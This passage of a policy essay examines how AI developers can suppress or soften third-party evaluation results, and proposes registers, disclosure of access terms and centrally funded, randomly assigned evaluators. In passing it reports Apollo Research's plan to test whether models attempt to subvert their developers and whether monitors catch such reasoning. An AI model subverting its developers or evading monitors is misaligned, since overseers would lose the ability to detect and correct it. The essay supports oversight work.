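OpenAI's models appear in nine of the 15 reports and Google's in none, though METR names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in piloting risk assessments. The list leaves out the *Frontier Risk Report*, so it understates METR's work with Google and Meta. METR's reports also concentrate on what models can do autonomously, so the list doesn't cover other dangers, such as biological weapons.

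xAI is a tempting case for suspicion. METR lists it among the companies that have provided access and usage credits, yet has published no evaluation report on an xAI model. But METR also uses such access for research and engineering, and the credits may have been for models that anyone can buy. The missing report is not evidence that xAI blocked one.

Comparing the two columns can't show whether developers soften what METR publishes. No developer appears in both columns, and METR published all the independent reports between February and June 2025. If the independent reports were harsher than the partnership reports, the difference could come from the models, the period or the amount of access METR had.

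Three independent reports are also too few for a reliable comparison, because even a striking difference could be due to chance. Suppose all three were adverse and only four of the 12 partnership reports were. If developers' involvement had no effect on the results, all three independent reports would still be among the seven adverse ones about 8% of the time.

A fairer test would compare a partnership report with an independent report on the same model, written after its release. METR says it occasionally evaluates released models without their developers' involvement, but its list contains no such pair. Even that comparison would show only the effects of the contract and the extra access. METR would want the developer's future cooperation in both cases, so any self-censorship could affect both reports.

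## Proposals for making missing results visible

Most of the proposed reforms close only one gap. For example, a public list of tests would expose an engagement that produced no report, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator from softening a report it did publish.

### Listing engagements before the results are known

An engagement register would be a public list where developers and evaluators record each engagement before anyone knows the results. Readers could compare the list with the published reports to see which engagements had no report. In the worked example, the chance that a case with no published report was adverse was 37% without a register and 68% with one.

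In medicine, a list of registered trials has helped reveal missing results. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration and compared them with what medical journals had published. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the agency's figure was 51%. The researchers could identify the 22 unpublished trials from the list alone, but they needed the agency's assessment of the results to identify the other 11.

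A registry entry for an AI test would list the developer, the evaluator, the questions the evaluator means to answer, the access it will have, who can block publication and when a report is due. The two parties would file the entry when they sign their agreement, because waiting until after the first results would let them leave out engagements that began badly. They would add later changes as dated amendments, so that readers could see if, for example, a question about deception was dropped partway through.

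Developers can fairly object that rivals could learn from an entry that an unreleased model exists. The parties could use a codename, or lodge a sealed entry with a third party that opens it when the model is released or after a year, whichever comes first. The one-year limit matters because some models are never released, and under terms like OpenAI's, their results can stay confidential indefinitely.

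If a developer withdrew, the entry would stay on the list, with the date, the party that ended the work and whether testing had begun. Withdrawing before any tests is weak evidence of trouble, but withdrawing after seeing a draft report is much stronger evidence. A milder rule would publish only the number of withdrawals. In the earlier example of a pooled report, three of the six companies that joined had weak monitoring, but two of those three left. Readers who knew that two companies had left and that one of the remaining four had weak monitoring could work out that the total was between one and three.

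The hardest part is getting everyone to use the register, since unlisted engagements would remain invisible. Leading medical journals solved much of this problem in 2005, when they began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. AI developers don't need journals, but evaluators could apply similar pressure because developers need them and there are few good ones. If the best-known evaluators refused unregistered work, the register would cover much of the field, though some developers would probably turn to evaluators that accept secrecy. The closest legal requirement is in a California measure, AB 1405, which Kalkar and colleagues say will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, but the resulting list will show only who the auditors are, not what they have audited.

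Registration doesn't guarantee a report either. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that only 41% of the clinical trials that US law required to report results within a year had done so on time, but because the trials were registered, they could identify the ones that hadn't.

### Reporting the terms and the refusals

Readers can't learn from a register what is missing from a published report. They can learn this only if the evaluator describes the conditions it worked under, including what it asked for and didn't get.

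The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, AEF-1 says an evaluator needs at least to be able to put open-ended queries to a model, and ideally to see the model's internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI. If other evaluators report under the same headings, readers can compare engagements and notice when an item is blank.

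Listing refusals adds little burden, mostly a few extra pages and some awkward conversations. Developers may worry that the list will look like an accusation when they had good reason to refuse, such as protecting customers' data, so it should give the reason for each refusal.

Redrafting AEF-1 would not remove its dependence on access and publication. It applies only to evaluators that already have access, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out, and the completed checklist normally reaches readers inside the evaluator's report. If a developer blocks the report, readers don't get the checklist either.

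AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have also drawn criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with the influence of future access. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the developer in the middle of a test, at four times the salary, also worries about being invited back, and writes a favourable report. The next version of the standard could cover pending job offers. Future access is harder to address, because an evaluator who declares a hope of being invited back will still have that hope.

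An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), questions whether the Forum's members are independent at all, given how many staff and funders they share with one another and with the industry. The head of Guidelight, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman also dismisses warnings that AI may destroy humanity as "crank claims", so part of the objection is to what these evaluators choose to study. Someone who takes those warnings seriously could still reasonably worry about the shared staff and funders.

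The open letter of 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further than disclosure. Its signatories, more than 100 at first, ask developers to accept five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control.
2. Each developer takes in several evaluators with different expertise, who may report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
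3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.
4. Developers don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

The most important rule on publication, part of the third condition, would allow developers to redact findings and evidence only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Developers could not redact a finding just because it was embarrassing, but "intellectual property" is broad enough that Anthropic could probably have used it to justify removing the evidence about its research speed from METR's report.

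The letter also calls for a "time-limited redaction process", which could limit either how long the developer has to make redactions or how long the redactions last. If only the developer's time is limited, the evidence can stay hidden permanently. If the redactions expire, outsiders could eventually check METR's reasoning, perhaps once rivals had caught up and the secrets were worth little. The second reading would be much more useful to readers, and the Forum should clarify which it means.

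OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix the problems assessors find before publication and could ask for redactions. The letter is compatible with a short delay for repairs but not an open-ended one.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the evaluation around the developer's safety claims. The evaluator tries to verify or falsify them, then reports publicly on them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows how this helps readers. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo is to assess four claims: that training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that the models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.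 It will publish two reports.

The four claims were public before the work was finished, so anyone can check the reports against them. If Apollo's reports covered only three, readers would ask about the fourth. In that respect the announcement works like a register entry for a single engagement. But a developer can leave out a claim it expects to fail. OpenAI's definition, which Constantin paraphrases, requires a safety claim to state its assumptions and limits. That helps an evaluator show that a claim is too narrow, but it doesn't help with a claim that nobody wrote down, so the evaluator also needs the right to add claims.

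A fixed timetable for publishing reports would also help, because readers would notice if one didn't arrive. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### Giving someone the full findings

A developer with good reason to keep evidence from the public may still be able to show it to someone who can judge whether the public version is fair. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving complete reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted text to the public. Under Transluce's arrangement at OpenAI, for example, a committee of the foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

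A board committee can order a repair and compare the two versions of the report. But it is part of the developer's own governance, sees only one company, and has no obvious reason to tell the public that something important is missing. In its letter, the Forum asks for "prompt and unfiltered" communication between evaluators and boards, so that managers can't soften the message.

A regulator that received every full report from every developer could, unlike any board, publish the percentage of all findings that were adverse next to the percentage for published findings alone, without revealing any single result. In the worked example, the two figures would be 30% and 19%. Comparing them would settle whether the published record is skewed. So far, outsiders have had to argue about this from contract terms and a few known cases.

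Each extra copy could leak, and the regulator would need staff who can understand what they are reading. A more serious objection is that the public would have to rely on one more institution that works in private. Government bodies can also have reasons to withhold findings. The UK AI Security Institute, which needs developers' cooperation, has published few reports on individual models.

### Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

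Disclosure rules don't remove an evaluator's incentive to protect its future access. An evaluator can comply with all of them and still write a gentler report in order to be invited back. The best evidence that changing this incentive works comes from an experiment on factory pollution.

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a pollution audit every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator for two years to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and kept the other 240 under the old one.

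The new system combined four changes. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. A separate team revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched that team's.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as would be expected if they had made up numbers to please clients. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful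 under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors.

The experiment tested the changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed. This matters for the AI proposals, which resemble some of the changes more closely than others.

Two proposals would pay evaluators from a central fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convening the first contributors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would have an independent body both fund and accredit evaluators. The clearinghouse looks safer, since an industry body that controlled the money could be reluctant to pay an evaluator that had annoyed several of its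 members.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. This would be a weaker check than the repeat measurements in Gujarat if the nonprofit examined an evaluator's procedures without retesting the model. The paper also calls for standard terms to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Such terms would still leave developers some choice of auditor, unlike random assignment.

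In the access model, this difference is large. With a central fund, an evaluator no longer risks losing its fee, but it still risks losing access next year. If someone other than the developer assigns the evaluators, an adverse report no longer reduces an evaluator's chance of being sent back, and most of the expected loss disappears. The developer could still be slow and unhelpful, but it couldn't pick a friendlier evaluator. A fund alone would therefore probably leave out the more powerful part of the Gujarat reform, independent assignment.

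Paying for accuracy is the hardest of these measures to copy in AI evaluation. A second team can check a reading of a chimney's emissions by measuring again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model meant to deceive anyone. Evaluators could then end up being paid for agreeing with whoever does the second check.

Assigning evaluators at random has practical problems too. The pool of evaluators is small, and a developer shouldn't have to accept a specialist in deception for a test of biological knowledge. If only two organisations can do a particular test, a random draw is little better than alternating between them. Developers also have good reasons to screen the people who will see their secrets. They could keep a right to object to an evaluator, provided they published each objection and the grounds for it.

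There are two further reasons for caution. Gujarat's plants couldn't refuse an audit, and their regulator could punish them, but most AI developers can still refuse one. The experiment also measured whether auditors reported truthfully to the regulator, not whether the public saw the reports, so it is good evidence about softened findings but not about consent clauses or unreported engagements.

Evaluators can remove some conflicts of interest without waiting for a fund. Apollo Research, for instance, does not let anyone evaluate an organisation in which they have a financial interest.

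### Independent verification organisations

Several American states want to require some of these safeguards through licensing. Kalkar and colleagues define an independent verification organisation as a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. They want it to issue its findings whether favourable or not, and to record which version it tested, what it left out and how those exclusions limit its conclusion. An evaluator that had to do this couldn't quietly drop an unfavourable finding, but the public would benefit only if the findings were published.

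Kalkar and colleagues also survey the laws. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate qualifying organisations but doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut has a pilot for up to five such organisations. Illinois has gone furthest, requiring large developers to undergo independent audits of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

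A licence can make things worse if it gives an evaluator credibility it hasn't earned. Credit rating agencies had official recognition from American regulators before 2008, but issuers still chose and paid them. Similarly, a licensed verifier that depends on the developer for its next contract has the same incentive as an unlicensed one. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mandate leaves oversight open to capture by the industry.

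### What developers have to publish now

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must document external evaluations in a report on each of their most capable models and keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must send the report to the European Commission's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing serious risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

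The Code requires developers to attach any available reports by their external evaluators, but only as far as confidentiality obligations allow, so a consent clause can still keep a report from the AI Office. More usefully, a developer that used no independent evaluator has to explain to the office why it was entitled not to. The office can then distinguish a model that no independent evaluator tested from one that was tested but had no results published, which outside readers usually can't do.

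The European Commission is still deciding who counts as an independent evaluator. Its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question that summer, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports what they discussed.

The main agreement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its embedded assessments meet its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

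A company could keep the pledge Anthropic describes without publishing anything, by hiring an auditor who reports only to its managers. The Accord should lead to more audits, which is good for safety, but if the reports stay private it will also lead to more unpublished findings. The White House could prevent some of this with little effort by asking each signatory to name its auditor and say whether the auditor may publish.

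### Whether stricter rules would mean fewer tests

These proposals may backfire while developers are free to refuse outside evaluation. Independent evaluation currently depends on what Kalkar and colleagues call the goodwill of a small group of companies, and Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit its four assessors. If an invitation comes with a duty to publish everything, a developer may invite fewer evaluators, or none.

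The damage would depend on which engagements are cancelled. In the worked example, 78 of the 100 results became public, and 15 of those 78 (about 19%) were adverse. Suppose a new rule requires publication of every result, and 20 engagements are cancelled because of it. If the 20 are typical, readers see 80 results, of which 24 are adverse. That is the correct share, 30%, so the public gains a good deal. But if 16 of the 20 would have had adverse results, readers see 14 adverse results out of 80, or about 18%, which is slightly more misleading than the record without the rule. The developers also never hear about those 16 problems from an outsider, so some may go unfixed.

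The second case requires developers to predict quite accurately which tests will go badly. They can sometimes do this because they run their own tests first. But a developer knows less when deciding whether to invite an evaluator than when deciding whether to approve a finished report, so moving the decision earlier should usually make it less selective. The objection is stronger when a developer already knows about a serious flaw than when it only worries that there might be one.

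The proposals also differ in how much developers must disclose. A register entry shows that a test took place, and a statement of terms shows what the evaluator couldn't do. Neither contains a finding, so they should deter fewer developers than a duty to publish in full. They would also give readers much of what they need to interpret an absence of published results, which makes them the sensible place to start.

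Governments can discourage developers from refusing audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests making audits a condition of selling AI to the public sector, especially for health and defence, so a developer that refused would lose customers. Illinois will make audits mandatory for large developers in 2028. But New York's experience with hiring software shows that a legal duty achieves little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them and nobody checks.

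There is some early evidence that developers will tolerate more openness than the objection implies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let evaluators describe the limits on their work, and neither refused to take part on those terms. But OpenAI may have accepted this partly because it was granting less access than it had promised. The fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 should provide better evidence. They intend it to involve broader and deeper access than their pilot, but haven't settled the details. By then Transluce should have reported what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI still widens the access, it will be harder to argue that this kind of disclosure drives developers away.
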